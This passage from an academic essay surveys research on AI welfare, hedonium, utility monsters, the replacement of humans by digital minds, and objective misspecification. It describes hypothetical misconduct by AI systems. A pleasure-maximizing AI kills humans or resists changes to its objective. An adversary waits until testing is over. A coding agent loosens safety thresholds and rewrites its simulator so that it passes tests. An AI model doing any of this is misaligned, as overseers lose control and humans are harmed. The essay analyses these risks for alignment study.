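Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews three of these studies. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about 171 different emotions. The main dimension along which the patterns of activity differed had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis on two smaller open models and found correlations of 0.83 and 0.76. But the same patterns were active in Claude for its own part in a conversation, for the user and for characters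 in a story. The patterns may therefore represent emotions in general rather than emotions the model itself has.

Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The answers were reasonably consistent, especially in larger models. Across 42 models, the answers also correlated moderately (0.47 on average) with the models' ratings of single conversations on a seven-point scale. Williams objects that these methods cannot distinguish pleasure from related states. A model would give the same answer whether it enjoyed one conversation more, preferred it, judged it to be better, or played a character who enjoyed it.

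In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) also studied representations of pain, which they distinguish from fear, sadness and general unpleasantness. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the pattern they found appears in 25 models and responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested models' choices instead of asking them how they felt. They extracted a pattern of activity that distinguishes pleasant passages from unpleasant ones, then added its positive or negative form while a model processed text about one of two meaningless "zones". They then stopped adding the pattern and asked the model to choose a zone. The visible text was the same in every condition, so only the model's stored internal record could affect the choice. It clearly did so in five of the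 seven models, and adding the pattern more strongly had a larger effect.

Two further results make this look less like pleasure. The effect was about as large when the text described somebody else's visit, which suggests that the model had recorded the zone as good rather than enjoyed being there. When Berg and Kaiser gave one model tools to control the added pattern, it regularly removed the negative form but did not tend to give itself the positive one. Olds's rats, by contrast, repeatedly pressed levers to stimulate their own brains, although Berridge's work suggests that even they may not have enjoyed it.

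A programmer who needed a definition of pleasure would be tempted to use these patterns, because software can find, measure and strengthen them. An AI with that definition could fill its computers with small language models in which the patterns are as strong as possible. No evidence so far shows that this would produce more pleasure than Armstrong's counter does, and the AI would have no reason to check.

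### Whether a second copy adds anything

Copying one pattern everywhere makes sense only if every copy adds to the total. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, a trillion identical devices contain only as much pleasure as one.

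Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. It would be strange if torturing someone became harmless because an exact copy of their brain state existed in another galaxy. The universe may be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably already occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause a new pain or pleasure.

The second argument raises a problem for anyone who wants to maximize a total. If there are already infinitely many pleasures and pains, adding one more device leaves the total infinite or undefined, even if Duplication is true. A hedonist would then need another way to compare outcomes.

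The only defender of Unification that Bostrom could find was Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap them a small piece at a time until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff argued that if you are one of the brains, you never move across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that there were two identical streams of experience throughout, and that the puzzle concerns which person is which.

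Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires, and someone splitting every wire lengthwise. He concludes that a second experience begins when insulation is placed between the halves, because they could then respond differently to different inputs. The strength of the current doesn't affect the computation, so a machine that took this view could double its total pleasure without using more electricity. It would presumably keep splitting its circuits until they were too thin to work.

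So Bostrom's arguments make Duplication the more plausible view, though not an easy one to apply. Unification would not do much to protect human lives either, because the machine could avoid wasted copies by making each device slightly different, perhaps with a marigold of a slightly different yellow.

### What a unit of pleasure could be

All of these calculations treat pleasure as a quantity. Knutsson doubts that it makes sense to quantify pleasure as precisely as the efficiency argument requires. We could not say whether a joule could produce more units of fear or more units of pride without knowing what a unit of either is, and he thinks that "pleasure per joule" has the same problem.

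One standard proposal defines a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference a person can notice, which is how Edgeworth defined his increments. Researchers could perhaps measure this in people by asking them, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a fish or for a device that nobody has designed yet. Knutsson adds that hardware built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might seem to exploit the definition. It could pass through millions of tiny steps without ever feeling anything we would recognize as great pleasure.

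Observing behavior does not give us a unit for measuring pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom note that multiplying all of an agent's preferences by the same number leaves its choices unchanged, so we cannot tell from its choices whether it cares a thousand times as much as another agent. It is also unclear how to measure duration. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than Ana might live through a thousand years of experience in one of her years, and the formula for total pleasure does not specify whose clock to use. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, examines whether felt time is what counts.

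Comparing pleasure with pain is harder still. By default, Shulman expected hedonium to produce as many units of pleasure per joule as dolorium would produce units of pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* questions the basis for this symmetry. On some views, the best possible state is the absence of any disturbance, so there is nothing positive to weigh against agony, and a universe of hedonium would be worth no more than an empty one.

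Some comparisons hold despite these doubts. A week of agony is worse than a mild headache in any unit, and a device that felt everything Ana feels on a fraction of the energy would be more efficient than Ana. But the machine also has to compare a butterfly loop with a giant mind, and 5,000 faint pleasures with one strong one. These comparisons require an exchange rate, and if there is no fact about which rate is correct, the programmers' choice of unit would determine what fills the universe.

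## Utility monsters and the replacement of humans

Some people object to hedonium because it has no plans, friends or memories and might not be anyone. That objection doesn't apply if humans are replaced by thinking beings who have full lives and enjoy them much more than we do. Philosophers were debating such beings long before anyone thought of building them.

### Nozick's monster and Parfit's reply

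Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in 1974, in the same book as the experience machine. The monster gains far more pleasure from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. An apple that gives an ordinary person one unit of pleasure might give the monster 100. Giving the monster the apple then raises the total by 99 units, as does giving it the next one, so a utilitarian seems obliged to let everyone else starve. Nozick thought this was unacceptable and counted it against utilitarianism.

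The monster must get unusual pleasure from apples and keep getting it however many it eats. If its enjoyment faded as it filled up, its thousandth apple might give it only half a unit of pleasure, and the total would be higher if a human ate that one. Utilitarians usually explain their preference for sharing by pointing out that people enjoy each extra apple less, which isn't true of the monster.

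The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, replied that nobody can imagine a utility monster. If giving it everything humanity has would produce the greatest total, its life must be millions of times as much worth living as a human's. Parfit thought that we cannot test a moral principle on a case we cannot imagine.

Parfit added that a large enough population would have the same effect as the monster. In an outcome he calls Z, an enormous number of people live on muzak and potatoes. They never suffer, but each has little happiness. Because there are so many of them, Z still contains more total happiness than a smaller world of excellent lives. Some people answer that we dislike Z only because we cannot grasp the combined value of billions of barely good lives. Parfit (2016) accepted that large numbers can mislead us, for example about what natural selection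 can achieve in millions of years, but denied that this explains most people's reaction to Z.

Parfit's reply to Nozick gives us good reason to distrust our intuitions about a single utility monster. It would not stop a pleasure-maximizing machine from favoring the monster, because the machine would only have to estimate how much pleasure the monster would feel.

### Routes to a super-beneficiary

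Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make utility monsters real. They consider "monster" an offensive name for someone who might live an extraordinarily good life, so they use "super-beneficiary" for any being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A super-patient is a being with superhuman moral status. If a human and a super-patient had equally bad headaches, the super-patient's would matter more. Classical utilitarians count a given amount of pleasure equally whoever feels it, which gives them a reason to reject super-patients but not super-beneficiaries.

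Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to superhuman welfare. One is to build minds of a more efficient size than ours. The others are:

| Route | How it would work | Theory of well-being it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Anyone with enough hardware could copy a mind quickly and exactly | Almost any |
| Cost of living | Digital minds would not need food, housing or medicine | Almost any |
| Speed | Fast hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one year | Almost any |
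| Hedonic skew | Designers could remove boredom and most pain | One that counts pleasure |
| Hedonic range | Designers could create pleasures too intense for a human brain | One that counts pleasure |
| Cheap preferences | A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist | One that counts satisfied desires |
| Strong preferences | A mind might want things much more strongly than people do | One that counts satisfied desires |
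| Objective goods | A mind might have deeper friendships, greater achievements and a spotless moral record | One that counts these goods in themselves |

Only two of these routes depend on pleasure, and even those don't depend on hedonism, since most theories of well-being count pleasure as one good among others. So a designer who had the AI maximize satisfied desires or a list of objective goods instead of pleasure would still have to deal with super-beneficiaries.

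The route that relies on strong preferences is doubtful because there is no agreed way to compare the strength of two agents' desires. Methods that give every agent an equal say avoid the comparison, but they may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to maintain. It also suggests that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, though a hedonist need not see that as a problem.

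An existing digital mind might gain a thousand years of life by moving to faster hardware, so it could have an enormous claim to resources even if we have no reason to create new people.

### One being or many

The Forum essay's main objection is that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways digital minds might outweigh us. They define a super-beneficiary by how efficiently it turns resources into well-being, but copying digital minds only increases their number. A trillion of them might have more total well-being than humanity without getting more well-being from each joule than we do.

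This criticism of the definition is fair, but it would make little difference to what a machine that maximizes total pleasure does. The machine would replace Ana with ten minds, each as happy as she is, if all ten could run on the energy she uses.

The difference matters more to people who care about fairness between individuals. Each of those ten minds needs its share of the energy to stay alive, just as Ana does, so none of them has a stronger claim than hers. They outweigh her only if we add their claims together. A single being whose life is a thousand times better than Ana's has more at stake than she does on its own. Someone who refuses to combine different people's claims can therefore justify favoring Ana over the ten minds more easily than over the single utility monster.

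### Hong's chain of swaps

In *Group prioritarianism*, the philosopher Frank Hong (2024) shows how hard it is to avoid replacement while judging outcomes only by how well off everyone is. He assumes that the resources needed for one happy human life could support ten super-beneficiaries, or "supers", each with 100 times as much well-being. He then considers a principle called Beneficent Replacement, under which any population that includes a happy human would be better if ten of these supers existed instead of that human, with no other difference.

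Suppose that 100 humans use all the resources in the universe, and we replace them one at a time with ten supers each until there are 1,000 supers and no humans. According to Beneficent Replacement, each population is better than the one before. Because "better than" is transitive, it follows that the population with no humans is better than the original one and every mixture along the way. Anyone who thinks the best future includes some humans therefore has to reject Beneficent Replacement.

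Most population axiologies imply it. The table compares the value that one human adds to a population with the value that ten supers add, on four of these theories. Each human has a well-being of 1 and each super has a well-being of 100.

| Theory | One human | Ten supers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Prioritarian, using square roots | √1 = 1 | 10 × √100 = 100 |
| Prioritarian, ignoring well-being above the human maximum | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
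| Critical level of 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 10 × (100 − 0.5) = 995 |

Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In the example, taking square roots cuts the advantage of a swap from 1,000 times to 100 times, but the swap is still a clear improvement. Even a prioritarian who ignored everything above the human maximum would prefer ten lives at that level to one. (The table assumes that the human being swapped has reached it.)

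On a critical-level theory, a life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some threshold. In this example, a swap would make things worse only if the threshold were above 111. Every life, human or super, would then make the world worse, so an empty universe would be best.

The average view also favors the swaps. After *k* of them, average well-being is

(100 + 999k) / (100 + 9k)

which rises from 1 to about 10 after the first swap and reaches 100 at the end. All these theories give each population a score, so their supporters could compare the first and last populations directly. The chain puts more pressure on people who have no formula but think that a single swap would be harmless.

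### Views that count only effects on people

Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people" suggests a reply. On a strong person-affecting view, one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for somebody. Many philosophers also think that never existing is not worse for the person who would have existed. If both claims are right, nobody is better or worse off when ten supers come into existence instead of a future human, so the swap does not improve the world and the chain does not start.

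Hong shows that such a view must treat the two outcomes as impossible to rank, not as equally good. Suppose a world with a being called Super Siri were exactly as good as one without it. Making Super Siri 100 times happier without harming anyone would then make the first world better than the second, although nobody would be better off than they would have been in the second. This contradicts the strong view. But if we cannot rank the outcomes, the view provides no objection to replacement either.

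A choice that Parfit made famous is also a problem for strong person-affecting views. If we exploit the environment, present people will have 110 units of well-being and future people 50. If we conserve it, present people will have 100, and so will a different set of future people. Most of us think we should conserve. But the future people who would have 50 would not exist if we conserved, so on the strong view exploiting the environment is no worse.

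A weak person-affecting view avoids this result by treating effects on particular people as only one of the things that matter. Overall well-being can then count in favor of conserving, but also in favor of the supers, so weak views do not rule out Beneficent Replacement.

The Forum essay points out that a person could think creating happy people is neutral without thinking an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. They might then have another reason to protect the climate. But if the reason is that we should choose those who will have better lives when we decide which people will exist, it also favors supers over future humans.

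### Hong's remedy

Hong's own theory gives priority to groups that are worse off, whether or not their individual members are. In one of his examples, a proposed shopping mall would destroy the habitat of 100 polar bears, each with five units of well-being a year. The mall would give 1,000 people one extra unit each, so building it would raise the total, but many people would think it wrong to wipe out the bears. Hong suggests that benefits to a group matter less when the group already has a lot of well-being.

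Let W_s be the total well-being of the supers and W_h that of the humans. The value of the world is

g(W_s) + g(W_h)

where *g* is a function that rises more slowly as well-being increases. Suppose *g* is the square root, humans get *x* percent of resources, and the supers turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently. The best division is the one that maximizes

√(1000 × (100 − x)) + √x

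which gives humans about 0.1 percent. If *g* is a logarithm, the supers' greater efficiency only adds a constant to the sum, so it has no effect on the best division, which is half each.

Under the square-root version, humanity survives by a margin of only 0.05 percent. The best division scores 316.39, and giving everything to the supers scores 316.23. If keeping humans caused even slight inconvenience, the best outcome might contain no humans. The logarithm has the opposite problem, because the score falls without limit as the human share approaches zero. No amount of happiness among the supers could then make up for the loss of humanity. Hong does not claim to know which function is correct.

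The theory also depends on what counts as a group. It would become ordinary prioritarianism if each person were a separate group, and it would favor giving everything to the supers if everyone were in the same group. Hong suggests that groups matter morally when membership explains large differences in well-being. But then oppression could raise a society's score by creating a new group. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of well-being began oppressing bald people slightly, and so split into groups with 500 and 499 units. Under the square-root version, its score would rise from about 32 to about 45.

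Hong avoids this absurd result by holding that we cannot compare populations containing different groups. He admits that, under this rule, creating a group through oppression would not make the world worse, which also seems wrong. But the rule lets him deny that we have any reason to create supers. Once they exist, he can say that a world with both groups is better than one where the supers have taken over completely.

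Hong says he chose a theory that would protect humanity, and he does not claim that it is the most plausible one. Even if the theory is right, it protects humanity as a group, not every person now alive. If the only resources were those that now support about eight billion people, 0.1 percent of those resources would support about eight million people.

### Three ways to lose our place

Comparing a population with its replacement leaves out how the replacement happens. People might stop having children, lose the competition for resources, or be killed. Most of us think these are very different, but they affect total pleasure only by changing who feels what.

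Suppose Ana has 50 years left to live and enjoys one unit of pleasure a year. Ten supers using the same resources would together enjoy 1,000 units a year.

| Use of Ana's resources over the next 100 years | Total pleasure |
|---|---|
| Ana for 50 years, then another human | 100 |
| Ana for 50 years, then ten supers | 50,050 |
| Ten supers from the start | 100,000 |

Letting Ana live out her life before the supers take over reduces the total by 49,950 units of pleasure. A machine that maximized the total would wait only if taking over at once would cause problems that reduced pleasure by at least that much. The last row also applies whether the supers buy up everything Ana needs or someone kills her. The totals would differ only by the suffering involved, and a painless killing might score higher than slow starvation.

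### Not creating more humans

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can design artificial replacements that would have significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently. He does not want anyone to force this on people, and nobody would have to kill themselves, because each generation could be smaller than the last until only artificial creatures remained. He leaves open whether this would be a duty, and calls it only the good and decent thing for our species to do.

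Shiller begins with the common belief that we should not greatly harm future generations for a small gain to ourselves, even if our choice affects who will be born. He argues that we should then also be willing to make small sacrifices to benefit future generations greatly. When our actions determine who will exist, we usually cannot make particular future people worse off than they would have been. Harming the future and refusing to improve it can then both only mean choosing a future with less well-being.

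Shiller also considers the value of human imperfections and diversity. If some imperfections make life better, designers could include the right ones, and it would be surprising if humans already had the ideal set. Artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and a few small human communities could survive for the sake of diversity. He admits that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that artificial minds had been created.

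The claim that we would lose little seems to be a weaker part of the argument. Shiller imagines the last humans living comfortably alongside their artificial descendants. But many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else, and artificial descendants might not satisfy that desire.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that such descendants could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. His argument does not depend on artificial offspring having better lives than ours, and it is compatible with also having human children.

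The extinction Shiller describes would also avoid part of what makes most extinctions terrible, because it would happen through falling birth rates and nobody would die early to bring it about. It would still leave no human survivors. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and that the key difference seems to be whether others survive them.

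### Outbidding humans for resources

If super-beneficiaries already exist, a simple utilitarian principle requires us to give them everything once we are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom argue that more familiar principles could also endanger us. Suppose a government taxes an automated economy to pay everyone a basic income, and digital minds qualify. As they multiply, an equal payment falls toward the amount a digital mind needs, which may be too little to keep a human alive. If the government instead tries to give everyone equal benefits for their money, most of the money will go to minds that are cheap to run. Digital minds could also outvote us as their numbers grow.

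The Forum essay replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Governments already pay disabled people extra because they have greater needs, and humans could receive more than digital minds for the same reason. This is a good answer for a fixed population, but no budget can cover a population that copies itself without limit. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying. Human societies would presumably restrict reproduction too if people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes.

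Nicholas Agar argues that we should avoid the problem by never creating beings whose claims would override ours. For someone who values good new lives, this could mean giving up most of what makes the future valuable.

Some artificial successors might have no claim of this kind. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, imagines Artemis, an individual who reflects on her reasons and directs her own life but might have no emotions, pleasures or pains. Mogensen argues that nothing can be good or bad for someone who has no feelings, but that Artemis would still deserve respect and we would have reason not to interfere with how she runs her life.

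However, Mogensen thinks Artemis's claim to our help would be weaker. We have some obligation to give money to a person who needs it for food, but not the same obligation to a person who wants it for their church, even if the church matters more to them. So an AI might be entitled to pursue its projects without being entitled to the resources that humans live on. A hedonistic utilitarian would reject the distinction because Artemis would feel nothing.

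### Killing and replacing

Peter Singer made replaceability widely known through his work on animals. If a farmer painlessly kills a happy hen and raises another that is just as happy, total happiness stays the same. As a preference utilitarian, who counted satisfied desires, Singer long argued that people are different because killing them frustrates their desires about their own futures. He has since become a hedonist, and on that view a frustrated desire matters only if it affects how someone feels. A hedonist can still object that killing people causes fear and grief, but that objection would not apply if everyone died at once without warning.

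Dale Jamieson described the same problem for humanity as a whole in 1984. Critics of total utilitarianism argued that it permits painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have existed replaced them. Knutsson (2017) notes that philosophers have hardly discussed this argument since, but often use a similar one against negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimize suffering. According to this "world destruction argument", a negative utilitarian who could painlessly kill everyone should do so, because nobody would then suffer.

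Knutsson argues that classical utilitarianism is no safer than negative utilitarianism. It would require someone to kill everyone on Earth, even if Earth were already a paradise without suffering, if the beings that replaced us had slightly more pleasure minus pain in total. In some cases, only the classical theory requires the killing. Suppose the present world has 10 units of pleasure and 4 of pain, and its replacement would have 100 of pleasure and 50 of pain. A classical utilitarian must favor the replacement because the balance rises from 6 to 50, while a negative utilitarian must oppose it because pain rises from 4 to 50.

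Knutsson finds the classical utilitarian's reason for killing worse than the negative utilitarian's. People sometimes accept killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots an attacker or a vet ends an animal's suffering, but they rarely accept killing to make room for someone happier. Knutsson is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism and doubts that positive well-being exists, but his comparison does not depend on these views.

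Torbjörn Tännsjö has welcomed the idea of happier artificial beings replacing humans, and pictures a sky in which every star is a blissful robot. But Knutsson knows of no passage in which Tännsjö supports killing people to bring this about, and Tännsjö may have a gradual replacement in mind.

A classical utilitarian can reply that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice, because an attempt might fail, start a conflict or destroy the chance of a good future. Knutsson accepts that a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI will probably be best by classical standards, but he thinks AI is one of the most feasible ways to kill everyone and replace us with many more beings. An AI with classical utilitarian values might use our bodies as raw material, or kill us to stop us from interfering. As it became more powerful, the risk of failure would give it less reason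 to be careful.

### The value of what already exists

In all these arguments, people matter because of how much well-being they have. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. We can value a thing for how much value it has, but also as the particular thing it is or for its special relation to us. Cohen observed that we cannot decide to cherish something only until a better one comes along, although we can decide to value it that way.

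Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, discusses Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought that this person treats the first statue as only a container for beauty. The machine similarly treats Ana as a container for pleasure.

Utilitarians can explain some of our reluctance to replace things. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that an object's historical significance can be valuable in itself, so a replacement that lacks it may not be better. Hedonists cannot give this explanation. Quigley's (2024) point in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that losing things we are attached to is painful is more useful to them, but an AI could prevent that pain by removing our attachments first.

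Nebel thinks Cohen's principle applies to too many things. A pleasant sensation is valuable in itself, but we would have no reason to keep it if a slightly better one could replace it. Nebel argues that people are different because they matter for their own sake, while pleasure matters for the sake of whoever feels it. We therefore have reason to keep Ana alive because living is good for her. The good lives of ten supers would not benefit her or cancel her loss.

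Neither Cohen's bias nor Nebel's reason for preserving people is absolute, so a large enough gain could in principle outweigh both. They are most persuasive when the replacement is only a little better, but Hong's supers produce 1,000 times as much well-being from the same resources. Nebel's principle also applies less clearly to people who do not yet exist. He accepts that coming into existence is not better for a person than never existing, so the principle gives us a reason not to kill Ana but no reason to create her grandchildren for their own sake. To defend the next human generation in this way, someone would have to argue that humanity itself is worth caring about for its own sake and that it is better for humanity to continue.

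## Is the danger in the ethical theory or in the strength of optimization?

Someone who thinks a machine should not replace Ana with ten supers could blame the theory, which values people only for the pleasure they feel, and expect a machine with a better theory to leave her alone. Or they could blame the strength of the optimization, and expect a powerful enough machine to cause a disaster by pursuing almost any theory. People who blame the theory should look for a better one, while people who blame the strength, whatever theory they believe, should want weaker machines or machines that do not maximize.

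Changing one factor at a time helps to separate these explanations. Jeremy has the theory without the strength. It adds up pleasure and harms nobody, so the theory does not cause the harm by itself. But this does not show that the theory is safe, because almost any goal is harmless in a weak system. If the Andersons had reversed a sign in the program, so that it recommended the most painful option, its users would have ignored it.

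### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm hold the strength of optimization fixed and vary the ethical theory. They imagine an unstoppable genie that appears and says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows instructions exactly, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

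The genie is superpowerful, meaning that it can reshape the world by whatever method is most efficient, including methods nobody would expect. It is also literal, meaning that it recognizes only precise statements of rules and values and has no common sense to fill the gaps.

If you give a powerful AI the goal of hedonistic utilitarianism, it fills the universe with hedonium. If you tell it to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you tell it to satisfy human desires, it rewires people to want something easy to supply. The rule "do not harm humans" is not much safer, because the AI needs a definition of harm, and defining harm by pain signals would go wrong in much the same way as defining pleasure.

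Muehlhauser and Helm also doubt that a machine could safely learn its principles from examples. They repeat a well-known story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well on the original photographs but badly on new ones. The original pictures with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows. A superintelligence would create situations unlike any in its training, where a mistake of this kind could matter a great deal.

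They leave Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and several other theories for readers to test, and do not claim that every theory fails. They favor giving a machine the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had, but admit that nobody knows how to work out what those values are.

The genie is good evidence that hedonism is not uniquely dangerous, since several rival theories end about as badly. But the test is unfair to all of them, because a genie that takes instructions literally turns any loose wording into a catastrophe. The test is also most informative about theories that require maximizing or minimizing something. Suppose the genie's only principle was that it must never act without the consent of everyone affected, and that this principle applied only to its own conduct. It would probably do nothing, which is useless but hardly a disaster. So the danger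 still depends partly on the ethical theory.

### When the measure of pleasure is perfect

Taking a definition literally causes trouble when it fails to capture what its author meant. Suppose the programmers define pleasure correctly and the machine measures it without error. The machine will no longer freeze people's faces or fill the universe with counters that feel nothing. It will still build hedonium, because those devices really do feel pleasure, and hedonium contains the most of it.

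Two gaps are therefore possible, one between the measure and pleasure, and one between pleasure and everything worth having. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens to such gaps under optimization. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, distinguishes four forms of the law. They tend to appear in the order shown as optimization grows stronger.

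| Form | What goes wrong | An example with pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest score is partly luck or error | The best-looking of a thousand plans for Ana's week is probably one whose pleasure the program overestimated |
| Causal | The agent changes a sign of the goal without changing the goal | A machine makes people smile by paralyzing their faces |
| Extremal | A connection that holds in ordinary cases breaks in extreme ones | Pleasure usually accompanies health and friendship, but hedonium has neither |
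| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the measure | Digital minds exaggerate their pleasure to get more resources |

*Embedded Agency* adds that the adversarial form is especially hard to detect while optimization is weak, partly because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over.

With a perfect measure, the score always matches the actual amount of pleasure, so the regressional, causal and adversarial examples no longer apply. The extremal example remains because it concerns the connection between pleasure and other goods. A hedonist would say that this connection never mattered, since the other goods were valuable only for the pleasure they brought. On that view, Goodhart's law gives no reason to fear a machine that measures pleasure correctly.

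### Complex and fragile values

Yudkowsky has given the best-known argument that a gap remains. He claims that human values are complex, meaning that no short description captures everything people care about. He also claims that they are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost all of them, with one important part missing, could be worth almost nothing. For example, a machine that had every human value except boredom, and so did not mind repetition, might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. He compares this to dialing nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted.

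Muehlhauser and Helm support the first claim with evidence that people do not know their own values well. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers then asked them to explain their choice, sometimes after using sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few noticed the swap, and the rest readily gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. One man said he liked her smile, although the woman he had originally chosen looked solemn.

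This shows that values are hard to report, not that they are complex. A man who cannot explain why he prefers one face to another might still have a simple preference. Muehlhauser and Helm also describe brain research suggesting that people's choices come from several competing systems, including one that plans toward goals and one that repeats whatever worked before. They suggest that, on reflection, we might endorse only the planning system, and that our values could then be simpler than our behavior. A hedonist might hope they would be as simple as pleasure, but the research gives no particular reason to expect that.

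The fragility of value depends much more on the strength of the optimizer than the complexity of value does. People who lack a sense of boredom, or do not care about art, live among us without destroying most of what is valuable. They have limited power and have to cooperate with others who care about different things. A sense of boredom becomes essential only when a single agent can choose the whole future.

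### What an incomplete objective costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which omitting something from an objective leads to disaster. In its model, a person cares about L features of the world and prefers more of each, but a robot's objective includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so raising one feature eventually means lowering another, and the robot keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

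If the world settles into a final state, every feature omitted from the robot's score will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the resources to raise its score, so the state would not be final. This need not be bad, because the minimum might be tolerable or the gains elsewhere might be worth the loss.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective is bad for the person. First, for every level *u*, the set of possible states that give the person a utility of at least *u* must be compact. This means roughly that the set doesn't extend forever in any direction, so changing the world far enough in any way makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, a feature omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimization will eventually push the person's utility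 down to any level, however low, whatever method the robot uses and whichever features its objective mentions. Compactness is necessary because without it, optimizing at least one incomplete objective would not have this result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose to give the system only revenue and engagement as its objective. The squares of the four features cannot add up to more than 100. With invented starting values, and a minimum of zero for each feature, the system might take this path:

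| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers would be pleased with the early results, but the system's score keeps rising after the total value has begun to fall, and the final state is worse than the initial one. The loss is limited only because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero.

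The theorem does not prove that maximizing total pleasure would be a disaster. Total pleasure is an incomplete objective of this kind only if other things matter too, which a hedonist would deny. Even someone who values friendship for its own sake might think that each extra unit of pleasure is worth as much as the last. For them, enough hedonium could make up for losing every friendship, so the compactness condition fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if, among other things, the benefit of adding more of each feature shrinks toward zero relative to its cost. A critic of hedonism therefore needs to argue both that other things matter and that the value of extra pleasure diminishes in this way.

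They also consider two remedies. If the robot could keep every omitted feature unchanged, every rise in its score would be a real gain, but it is hard to protect features that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person could regularly give the robot a new objective based on what matters most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. A strong pleasure maximizer would have a reason to interfere, because a new objective would probably lead to less pleasure.

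### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. They define catastrophe as results clearly worse than the best that uninformed behavior would achieve. They compare random behavior with the skilled pursuit of a random goal. A humanoid robot that moves at random falls over, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random score may rearrange the whole world.

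In one example, a coding agent manages the software for a power grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they cannot list every trick in advance.

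Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on the information needed to avoid catastrophe. In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and it is

bits ≥ (1/a) × D

Here *a* is the chance that the agent can attain a given outcome, and D measures how much more often the designer wants a safe result than chance would provide. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a appears because the agent probably cannot attain a given safe outcome, so the designer has to supply many alternatives.

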